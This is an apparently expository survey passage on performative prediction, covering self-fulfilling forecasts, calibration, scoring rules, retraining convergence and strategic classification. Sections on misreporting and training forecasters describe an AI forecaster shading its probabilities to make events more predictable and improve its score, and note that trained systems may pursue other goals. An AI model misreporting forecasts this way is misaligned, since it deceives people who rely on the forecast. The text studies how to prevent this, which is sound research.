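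For example, suppose that good news makes a candidate's supporters complacent, so that a forecast of p gives the candidate a 0.9 − 0.6p probability of winning. A forecast of 80% lowers the chance of winning to 42%, which is the kind of failure Morgenstern had in mind. But a forecast of 56.25% makes the chance exactly 56.25%. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

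There can be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example,

g(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but all three are perfectly calibrated. Only one forecast can be correct if the probability always moves by less than the forecast does, that is, if the slope of g stays between −1 and 1 by some margin.

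Threshold rules break the assumption of continuity because a tiny change in the forecast can trigger a different action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability is correct. Boeken and colleagues solve the problem with action-conditional predictions, which give the probability of many cases as 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and are correct whatever the officials do.

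### Stable and optimal forecasts

Whether a correct forecast is also a good one depends on how one scores it. Take the squared error (y − p)², where y is the outcome, 0 or 1. If the event has probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q = 1/2. An ordinary forecaster can only reduce (q − p)². If the forecast affects the event, then q = g(p), and the forecaster can also reduce the error by making the event more predictable. The performative risk of p is therefore

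(g(p) − p)² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

A forecast p is performatively stable if no other forecast would have had a lower error on the outcomes that p produced. With q held at g(p), the best forecast is g(p), so p is stable exactly when g(p) = p. For a single probability under squared error, "stable" and "correct" therefore mean the same thing. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. The difference between stability and optimality resembles the one between swap regret, which holds the outcomes fixed, and policy regret, which lets them change.

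A simple family of examples shows how far apart the two can be. Let

g(p) = (1 − s)/2 + s × p,

where s, between −1 and 1, is the strength of the forecast's influence. If s is positive, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If s is negative, it makes the event less likely. The forecast 1/2 is correct for every s, because g(1/2) = (1 − s)/2 + s/2 = 1/2. Substituting g into the performative risk and simplifying gives

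1/4 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 1/2)².

The forecast p = 1/2 has the lowest risk when s is below 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2s is positive, and the highest risk when s is above 1/2, where the factor is negative.

| Influence s | Chance of the event after a forecast of 100% | Risk of forecasting 50% | Risk of forecasting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
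| 0.8 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

When s = 0.8, a forecaster who announces 100% is wrong about the probability by ten percentage points, but has less than half the squared error of one who correctly announces 50%. Announcing 0% would give the same squared error as announcing 100%, since the event would then have a 10% chance. A forecast that minimizes squared error can therefore be undesirable, for example if announcing 100% makes a bank run more likely.

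### Finding calibrated forecasts when people react

The existence proofs require someone to know g, but a real forecaster sees only the outcomes that follow each announcement. Perdomo's method does not require knowing g. In his setting, each person has features x, and the forecaster announces a number p, which may be drawn at random from a distribution f(x). The outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way. This is called outcome performativity because the forecast can change the outcome but not the features.

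Perdomo calls the predictor f ε-performatively multicalibrated for a collection C of test functions if

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where the average is over the data that f itself produces. The strength of the requirement depends on C. If C contains only the constant function 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, which according to Perdomo is what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked for. Adding tests that pick out particular groups of people or ranges of forecasts makes the requirement stricter. Decision calibration, from the previous section, has the same form, with tests that pick out the cases in which the forecast leads to a given action.

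The method relies on algorithms that forecast one case at a time and keep the totals Σ_t c(x_t, p_t) × (y_t − p_t) small for every test, even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts can't do more damage than such an adversary. Perdomo runs the algorithm on n people in turn and keeps the rules f_1, …, f_n that it used. For each new person, the final predictor picks one of these rules at random and announces its forecast. If the algorithm's totals are at most R(n), then with probability at least 1 − δ the error ε of this predictor is at most

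R(n)/n + 4 × √[(log|C| + log(1/δ)) / n].

Known algorithms keep R(n) on the order of √n, so the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2). No method can improve on this rate in general, because even the error in estimating the bias of an ordinary coin shrinks no faster. The proof does not require people's reactions to be smooth, but the guarantee for later use of the final predictor requires them to stay the same. If the public learns to distrust the forecasts, that guarantee no longer holds, though the one for the sequence of n forecasts still does.

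Perdomo illustrates the method with K29, an algorithm that Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two pairs of features and forecasts are. For a new person with features x_t, it computes

S_t(p) = Σ_{i<t} k((x_t, p), (x_i, p_i)) × (y_i − p_i),

the total of past errors, weighted by their similarity to a forecast of p for this person. A positive S_t(p) means that similar forecasts have been too low. K29 then chooses its forecast as follows.

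1. If S_t(1) ≥ 0, it announces 1.
2. Otherwise, if S_t(0) ≤ 0, it announces 0.
3. Otherwise S_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and a binary search finds a forecast at which it is zero.

In each case, (y_t − p_t) × S_t(p_t) is zero or negative whatever the outcome, so the new error never adds to the existing imbalance. Each error can be represented as a vector in a high-dimensional space. The new vector never has a positive component along the sum of the old ones, so the squared length of the sum grows by at most the squared length of the new vector. After T cases, the length of the sum is at most of order √T, so the average error is at most of order T^(−1/2).

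With a constant kernel, which tests only the overall average, every K29 forecast is 0 or 1. K29 forecasts 1 when past outcomes add up to at least as much as past forecasts, and 0 otherwise. The two totals never differ by more than one case, so the forecasts match the average outcome almost perfectly, but people can learn nothing about their own risk from them. A larger collection of tests rules this out but needs more data. For 100 tests, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound for K29 requires about 177,000 cases.

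### From calibration to stability

Perdomo also proves that a multicalibrated predictor is performatively stable for yes-or-no outcomes when the loss is half the squared error. The collection C must contain the test p − 1/2 and, for each h in a set H of alternative predictors, the test h(x) − 1/2. The proof compares the real outcomes with hypothetical ones, in which each person's outcome is "yes" with the forecast probability p.

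- The predictor's loss on the real outcomes is at most ε higher than on the imaginary ones. Changing y from 0 to 1 changes the loss by 1/2 − p, so the difference between the two average losses is the average of (1/2 − p) × (y − p), which the test p − 1/2 limits.
- On the imaginary outcomes, no h can beat the predictor, because the forecasts are the true probabilities.
- The loss of h on the imaginary outcomes is at most ε higher than on the real ones, because of the test h(x) − 1/2.

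Adding these up, the predictor's loss on the data it produces is at most 2ε above that of any alternative in H.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the result to forecasts that also change people's features. It proves that choosing at random among the models produced by any no-regret algorithm is approximately stable. A single stable model may not exist, and when one does, it can be computationally hard to find.

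### Passing every continuous test

A stable predictor can nevertheless have almost the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo's example has no features, and the probability of the event is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

No single forecast is correct, since g always misses it by one percentage point. Now let the forecaster toss a coin and announce either 1/2 or 1/2 + α, where α is tiny. The event happens one point too often after the lower forecast and one point too rarely after the higher one. For any test c that depends only on the forecast, the two errors combine to

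0.005 × [c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)].

If c is continuous, this goes to zero as α does, so the forecaster passes every continuous test. But its squared error is about 1/4, the same as for a coin toss. Announcing 0 would have made the event's probability 0.01 and the squared error 0.01, and announcing 1 would have done equally well. The randomised forecaster is almost exactly as bad as the worst single forecasts, 0.49 and 0.51, which have a squared error of 0.2501. Kehrenberg and colleagues also conclude from this work and that of Oesterheld and colleagues that perfect calibration does not guarantee a low performative risk.

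The restriction to continuous tests matters even more for threshold rules. In the Covid example, a forecaster who announces 50% or 50.1% with equal probability also passes every continuous test in the limit, because the wave comes half the time. But the wave always comes after a forecast of 50% and never after one of 50.1%, so for officials with a cut-off of 50%, each forecast is off by about 50 points.

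Randomising differently would not help. When p is above 1/2 the event never happens, so each such forecast is more than 1/2 too high. Every other forecast is at least 1/2 too low, because the event then always happens. At least one of these two groups contains at least half of all forecasts, so one of the two averages E[(y − p) × 1{p > 1/2}] and E[(y − p) × 1{p ≤ 1/2}] is at least 1/4 in absolute value. Randomising helped against Foster and Vohra's adversary because it could not see the drawn forecast in advance, but officials react to the forecast they hear. Perdomo's theorem therefore does not give officials a forecast they can safely compare with their cut-off.

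### Why a forecaster may misreport

So far, the forecaster has been trying to be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what happens if the forecaster, a person or an AI system, instead tries to get the best expected score and knows how its forecasts affect the event. The score comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose forecasts don't affect the event gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

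The slope of the performative risk at p is

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p),

where g′ is the slope of g. The term 2(p − g(p)) is the ordinary reward for accuracy. The term g′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the event. At a correct forecast, the accuracy term is zero but the influence term usually isn't, so a small lie improves the score. The exceptions are forecasts with no influence at the margin and forecasts of exactly 1/2. The family of examples above had its correct forecast at 1/2, which is why honesty could be optimal there.

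Suppose instead that g(p) = 0.3 + 0.3 × (p − 0.3), so that the only correct forecast is 30%. A forecaster who honestly announces 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21. Announcing 15% lowers the chance of the event to 25.5% and the expected error to its minimum of 0.201. Anyone who relies on this forecast underestimates the risk by 10.5 points, although the forecaster knows the truth and has only modest influence on the event.

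Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction with a slope below 1 that makes the forecast correct but gives some other forecast a better score. They also prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and optimal.

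Their bounds limit the damage. If the slope of g never exceeds L in size, then under squared error an optimal forecast satisfies

|g(p) − p| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|,

so it is wrong by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the distance between the optimal forecast and the correct one is at most L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2|. The 30% example reaches both limits exactly: 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 and (0.3/0.7) × 0.35 = 0.15.

In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst errors matched these bounds for slopes up to 0.5. They also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five outcomes. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the distribution it produced was 0.10, and the bounds based on L alone were usually far too pessimistic. Misreporting is therefore common among reactions of this kind, but the simulations don't measure how strongly people react to real forecasts.

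### Scoring rules that encourage honesty

For events with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the incentive to misreport as small as one likes. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function G(p), the expected score for correctly reporting p. The error of an optimal forecast p is at most L × |G′(p)| / G″(p). If G′(p) = e^(kp), this bound is L/k at every p, so increasing k reduces it.

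This guarantee requires a very uneven scoring rule. With L = 0.5 and a permitted error of one percentage point, k has to be 50. The rule then penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Training an AI system on this score would give it little incentive to learn to forecast well near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given L.

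Honesty also doesn't determine which of several correct forecasts to choose. In the bank run example, the exponential score is higher for a correct forecast of 90% than for a correct forecast of 10%, so it rewards the forecaster for causing a run. Squared error scores the two equally, but a forecaster who minimises it would announce neither. Expected squared error is lowest, at 0.054, when the forecaster announces a run with certainty, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

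Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for forecasters who make a separate prediction for each action. Suppose people choose an action with a hard-to-predict outcome whenever the forecasts are roughly correct, and one with an easy-to-predict outcome otherwise. The forecaster can then score better by lying. Every scoring rule of the usual sort, unless it is constant or otherwise uninformative, rewards lying under some reaction of this kind.

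Their solution is to pay for accuracy alone and remove the reward for predictability. If someone announces the same forecast p in n similar cases and the event happens in a fraction q̂ of them, the penalty is

(q̂ − p)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in q̂, so the expected penalty is exactly (g(p) − p)². In the 30% example, this penalty is zero for the honest forecast and 0.011 for the forecast of 15%. The method needs at least two comparable cases with the same forecast, which a hospital has but an election forecaster may not. It also gives the same expected penalty to the forecasts of 10% and 90% in the bank run example.

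### Training forecasters to ignore their influence

Another approach keeps the score but changes how the forecaster learns from it. Treutlein and Hudson suggest training AI forecasters to fit their predictions to the world without using those predictions to change it. This means dropping the influence term g′(p)(1 − 2p) from the slope of the performative risk and following only 2(p − g(p)). Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the learning algorithm then ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. The remaining term is zero only when the forecast is correct.

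Some ordinary training methods already do this. If a system announces p, observes y and adjusts p to reduce (y − p)², it treats y as given, so the average gradient it follows is 2(p − g(p)). In the bank run example, a forecaster that makes small adjustments this way moves towards 10% if it starts below 60%, and towards 90% if it starts above. The starting point determines whether a run becomes likely, and the forecaster has no incentive to prefer either outcome. Other training methods reward influence over the outcome. A system that tries many forecasts and keeps those with the best scores will learn which forecasts make events predictable.

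Treutlein and Hudson find the same division among definitions of regret. If regret is calculated with the event's probability fixed at g(p_t) in each round, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error |g(p_t) − p_t| does, given some continuity assumptions. If the calculation instead includes how other forecasts would have changed the outcomes, regret vanishes only for forecasters that approach the optimal forecast.

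Prediction markets can also reduce the incentive to manipulate outcomes. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader's influence on the public forecast is proportional to their share of the capital. With squared error and a slope of 0.3, a trader with 1% of the capital misreports by at most 0.15 percentage points. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to a correct one, but a single large trader can still push it away from a correct forecast.

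Treutlein and Hudson describe several limits of their proposal. A developer who compares many training methods and keeps the one with the lowest total error may select a method that exploits the forecasts' influence on outcomes, even if each method has a stop-gradient. A trained system may also pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on when given new questions. And a correct forecast can have terrible consequences, so they think the safest AI forecasters would predict only things they can't affect.

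### Do self-fulfilling forecasts escape scrutiny?

One philosophical objection to self-fulfilling predictions is that they hide mistakes. People can discover a mistake in the data, the model or the way they use it when a prediction turns out false, but a self-fulfilling prediction comes true despite the mistake. If police send extra patrols wherever a model predicts crime, they record more crime there, even if a software fault has made the predictions random. Comparing the predictions with these records then increases confidence in the model, and training on the records can entrench the fault.

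Perdomo's results support a strong form of this objection. For yes-or-no outcomes, multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability, meaning that none of the chosen tests can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones drawn with the forecast probabilities. An auditor who applied these tests would conclude that the forecaster was merely describing the world well, and could not distinguish the bank with a 90% chance of a run from one that was already in trouble.

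Most self-fulfilling forecasts only partly fulfil themselves, though, so they make errors harder to notice but don't hide them completely. In the family g(p) = (1 − s)/2 + s × p, s measures how much the forecast p influences the event's probability, g(p). If the forecast is 90%, the event happens 50% of the time when s = 0 and 82% of the time when s = 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 8. An auditor needs about 6 cases for the gap to reach two standard errors when s = 0, and about 92 when s = 0.8.

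The objection is less convincing in its claim that this problem is unique to self-fulfilling forecasts. With s = −0.5, a forecast of 90% lowers the chance of the event to 30%, a mismatch anyone would notice. But once the forecaster corrects the forecast to 50%, the event happens half the time, so the mismatch is gone even though the forecast still affects the event. Comparing any correct forecast with outcomes will therefore not reveal its influence, whether that influence is self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

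This is a problem for proposals to make forecasters honest. With s = 0.8, a forecaster who minimises squared error announces 100% for an event that then happens 90% of the time, and an auditor can detect the discrepancy. If a forecaster trained to ignore its influence announces 50%, the event happens 50% of the time, so the auditor finds no discrepancy.

Varying the forecasts at random would reveal the influence in both cases. If s = 0.8 and half the people receive a forecast of 40% and the other half 60%, the event happens to 42% of the first group and 58% of the second. With about 75 people per group, the expected difference would just reach statistical significance by Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula. A school district could vary its scores between pupils, but a newspaper can publish only one forecast of a bank run.

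## Proofs for models retrained on data they have changed

Banks and email providers deploy a model that scores everyone, rather than announcing a single probability, and people react to the model as a whole. Loan applicants pay off a credit card that counts against them, and fraudsters rewrite their messages to get past a filter. The usual response is to retrain the model on fresh data, but the new model then changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this cycle converges and how good the final model is.

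In their framework, a model is a list of parameters θ, such as the weights in a credit score. The distribution map gives the distribution D(θ) of cases z = (x, y), features and outcome, that results from deploying θ. The expected loss of a model θ′ on the data that θ produces is

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ).

The performative risk of θ is DPR(θ, θ). Retraining replaces the current model θ_t with the model θ_{t+1} that minimises DPR(θ_t, ·), so a performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes stability easy to check, by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce.

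The framework assumes that the distribution map gives the same data distribution each time the same model is deployed, whatever happened in between. This excludes cases where people take longer to react than the institution takes to retrain.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. The map is ε-sensitive if W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
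- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the loss changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in θ or in z.
- The strong convexity γ says how sharply the loss curves upwards: ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on D(θ). The theorem states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

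The argument is short if we suppose that the minima don't lie at the edge of the permitted range.

1. If θ and θ′ are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart.
2. The average gradient at any given point therefore differs by at most βεd between the two data sets.
3. On the data from θ′, the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the minimum. On the data from θ, it is at most βεd.
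4. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from a minimum. So G(θ′) is at most βεd/γ away from G(θ), the minimum on the data from θ.

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a unique stable point. For example, when εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce its distance from that point by a factor of about 1,000. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this theorem to the fixed-point results of Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani. Unlike those results, the theorem also gives a way to find the fixed point.

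The theorem assumes that the institution sees the whole distribution in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β) and a sample size of order 1/(εδ)^m, where δ is the permitted distance from the stable point and m is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten features, one outcome and εδ = 0.1, that means about 10^11 cases per round, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. No lender has that many customers, so the theorem describes an idealised version of retraining.

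### When it doesn't

Suppose the model predicts θ for everyone, everyone's outcome is y = 1 + εθ, and the loss is (y − θ)². Here β and γ are equal, so the critical value of ε is 1. Retraining sets θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t.

| Sensitivity ε | Successive models, starting from 0 | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … | None |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1 |

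In the last row, the stable model predicts perfectly, because everyone's outcome is −1 when the model predicts −1. Retraining still moves away from this model.

Strong convexity is also necessary to guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and every outcome is y = εθ. If the current θ is positive, so are the outcomes, and retraining minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. The outcomes then become negative, and retraining sets θ to 1. This cycle continues for any positive ε, however small. Adding a penalty on large parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex and can stop the cycle, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

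Another remedy is to train each new model on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems than plain retraining, and that it can be faster than the best worst-case rate possible with plain retraining. For example, if y = 1 − 1.5θ, plain retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, with ever larger swings. Training on the last two data sets together dampens the swings, and the model approaches the stable value of 0.4. This averaging would not help if y = 1 + 1.5θ, because both data sets would then be on the same side of the stable value.

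Threshold rules can make the sensitivity infinite. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, as with the distancing policy in the previous section. Moving θ from 0.499 to 0.501 changes every outcome by 1, so ε would have to be at least 500, and a closer pair of models would require an even larger ε. Retraining with squared loss makes θ alternate between 0 and 1, and no model is stable, but θ = 1/2 is still optimal.

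In a large population with varied scores, a small change in the cut-off affects only the few people whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs, so the data may change gradually. But the other two conditions, smoothness and convexity, still fail if the loss depends on the decision, because a person's loss jumps when the cut-off passes their score. To avoid the jump, researchers train on a smooth substitute for the number of wrong decisions or replace the cut-off with a steep ramp.

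### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance d between any stable model and any optimal one is then at most

2 × L_z × ε / γ.

On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least (γ/2)d² higher than the stable model's. The optimal model can offset this only by producing data that are easier to predict, and that change in data lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. So (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

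The two models can be far apart in their forecasts but close in performance. In an example from the same paper, a feature x is 1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of 1/2 + θx, and the event has a probability of 1/2 + μx + εθx. The performative risk under squared error is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.143. For people with x = 1, it forecasts 64%, and the event happens 64% of the time. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. For the same people, it forecasts 75%, but the event happens 67.5% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower risk, 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable model.

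With stronger influence, retraining can converge to the worst model available. If μ = 0, this example becomes the family of self-fulfilling forecasts from the previous section, with ε as the influence s. The stable forecast of 50% is then the worst one if ε is above 1/2, but retraining still converges to it if ε is below the critical value of 1. When ε = 0.8, a forecaster who starts at 100% moves to 90%, then 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually to 50%. The squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.154, then 0.189, and approaches 0.25. Each round improves the fit to the latest data but makes the next data harder to predict. The distance bound still holds but is useless here, because it permits a distance of 0.8 and no model is more than 0.5 away from the stable one.

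One could instead minimise the performative risk directly, taking the model's effect on the data into account. This is much easier if the risk is convex, because a local search then leads to the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic took this approach in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner note in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) that the approach depends on proving or assuming convexity, and that the risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex and the effects are relatively weak. In the example with the feature x, the risk is convex only for ε up to 1/2, which is half the critical value for retraining.

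The performative risk can also be convex when retraining does not converge. It is convex for any ε if the data shift in proportion to θ and the loss is jointly convex in the data and the parameters. The runaway example y = 1 + 2θ meets these conditions, so a direct search would find the perfect model that retraining moves away from.

### People who change their features

Strategic classification is the study of people who alter their features to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues describe it as a distribution map with three steps: draw a person (x, y) from the original population, let them choose new features x′ that maximise their benefit minus the cost of the change, and record (x′, y). The features change but the outcome doesn't, which is the reverse of outcome performativity. The performatively optimal classifier is the best one for the institution given these reactions. Economists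 call it the Stackelberg equilibrium, after a model in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond.

To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants want a low predicted risk of default. An applicant's benefit is −θ·x′, and the cost of the change is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ.

Each applicant lowers each feature in proportion to its weight in the score, and by more when features are easier to change. This shifts the whole population by εθ, so the map is ε-sensitive. These applicants care about the score itself. If they cared only about passing a known cut-off, those who already passed or could not reach it would not change their features.

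The simulation used records of 18,357 people from a public credit data set, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights that set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the critical sensitivity was at most 0.027.

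Only one of the tested values of ε, 0.01, was low enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Perdomo and colleagues also tried updating the model by one gradient step per round. This method also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met its stricter condition. In a version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one at low sensitivity, and retraining oscillated at high sensitivity.

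These results suggest that the theoretical condition is cautious, at least for this kind of reaction. They can't show how real borrowers behave because, although the records were real, the reactions followed a formula that the researchers chose to fit the theory.

### Learning from each deployment

An institution that settles on a stable model may keep doing worse than it could indefinitely. In the example with ε = 0.3, it loses about 0.005 per round compared with the optimal model. If it can simulate people's reactions accurately, it could use the simulation to look for a better model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest. Otherwise it has to deploy other models and observe the results.

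This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the payoff of the arm they pull. Here each model is an arm. Jagadeesan and colleagues define the performative regret of deploying θ_1, …, θ_T as

Σ_t [E PR(θ_t) − min over θ of PR(θ)],

where PR is the performative risk. This is a form of policy regret, but because the distribution map has no memory, there is no need for the long batches that Arora and colleagues used.

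There are infinitely many models, so the institution needs some assurance that similar models have similar risks. If the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit of change in the parameters and L_z per unit of change in the data, then

|PR(θ′) − PR(θ)| ≤ (L_θ + εL_z) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

A standard method, the zooming algorithm, uses this bound to explore coarsely at first and more finely around promising models.

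Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that a bank learns more than a gambler does. After deploying θ, it has a sample of applicants and outcomes, and it can calculate the loss that any other model θ′ would have had on that sample. This is an estimate of DPR(θ, θ′). The bank doesn't know how the applicants would have differed under θ′, but that difference is limited:

|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ εL_z × ‖θ − θ′‖.

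The term L_θ has disappeared. If nobody reacts to the model, ε is zero and the bank learns everything from one deployment, apart from sampling error, whereas the gambler would still have to try arms across the range.

Their algorithm works in phases, each with half the error tolerance of the one before.

1. Spread candidate models over the region still under consideration. The spacing is the tolerance divided by εL_z, so weak reactions require few candidates.
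2. Deploy a random candidate until the sampling error is below the tolerance, and use the data to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk of every model.
3. Discard each model whose lower bound is clearly above the smallest upper bound. This can eliminate whole regions in which the bank has never deployed a model.
4. Continue with the remaining candidates, then start the next phase.

The table lists the assumptions behind these guarantees and the ones for retraining. All of these guarantees require an ε-sensitive map without memory. The regret bounds assume losses between 0 and 1 and leave out constants, logarithms and the number of cases per deployment. The zooming dimension d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are nearly optimal.

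| Method or comparison | Further assumptions | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Perdomo and colleagues) | β-smooth, γ-strongly convex loss; ε < γ/β | Distance to the stable model shrinks to at most εβ/γ of its size per round |
| Stable and optimal models (Perdomo and colleagues) | γ-strongly convex loss; limited change with the data (L_z) | Distance of at most 2L_zε/γ |
| Zooming algorithm | Limited change of the loss with the parameters (L_θ) and the data (L_z) | Regret of T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_θ + εL_z)^(d/(d+2)) |
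| Reusing each deployment's data (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Limited change with the data; known ε and L_z; a model class that isn't too complex | Regret of √T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (εL_z)^(d/(d+2)) |
| Linear shifts (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Data of the form z₀ + μθ, with μ unknown; limited change with the data | Regret of √T × max(k, √(km)), for k parameters and m data dimensions |

With 10,000 deployments, d = 10, L_θ = 1, εL_z = 0.1 and all other constants set to 1, the zooming bound is about 5,000, half of the largest possible loss. Reusing the data reduces the bound to about 780. Neither bound requires convexity.

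The result for linear shifts avoids the poor scaling with dimension. The algorithm estimates μ from the average data in each round, then deploys the model with the lowest plausible risk. The simulated credit applicants' features shift linearly, by −εθ.

The general algorithm requires a value for ε, which an institution can hardly measure before it deploys a model. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) gives methods that don't require ε, although their guarantees still depend on how sensitive the data actually are to the deployed model. Reusing a sample to evaluate another model also requires the outcome of everyone in the sample. This requirement is harder to meet in lending, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

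### Moving a cut-off in safe steps

Bandit algorithms sometimes deploy models that are likely to perform poorly in order to collect informative data. That may be unacceptable when a poor model leads to bad loans or missed diagnoses. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the more modest goal of keeping the expected loss below a target α at every step, and adjusts only a cut-off while leaving the model unchanged.

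In their credit example, a model gives each applicant a risk score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the bank automatically approves those with f(x) ≤ 1 − λ. A higher λ is stricter, and λ = 1 approves practically nobody, so it is safe. The procedure starts there and collects n cases. It then looks for the lowest λ that satisfies

R̂(λ_{t−1}, λ) + c + τ × (λ_{t−1} − λ) ≤ α.

The first term is the average loss that λ would have had on the cases collected under the current cut-off λ_{t−1}. The second is a margin for sampling error, and the third is a margin for people's reactions, which grows with the size of the step. The bank adopts the new cut-off, collects new cases and repeats the calculation until the steps become very small. With α = 0.3, c = 0.03 and τ = 1.4, the first step can lower λ by at most (0.3 − 0.03)/1.4, or about 0.19, even if the sample contains no losses.

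The guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the sensitivity, here the rate at which the distribution of losses can change with the cut-off. People's reactions to the move from λ_{t−1} to λ_t then raise the expected loss by no more than the third term allows for. With probability 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α at every step, and after at least one step it ends no lower than α − Δα, where Δα is a tolerance that the user chooses. This lower bound matters because approving nobody would also keep the loss below α. The proof assumes that the loss falls continuously as λ rises, so Li and colleagues replaced the hard cut-off with a very steep ramp in their experiments. They expect the theory can be extended to losses that jump.

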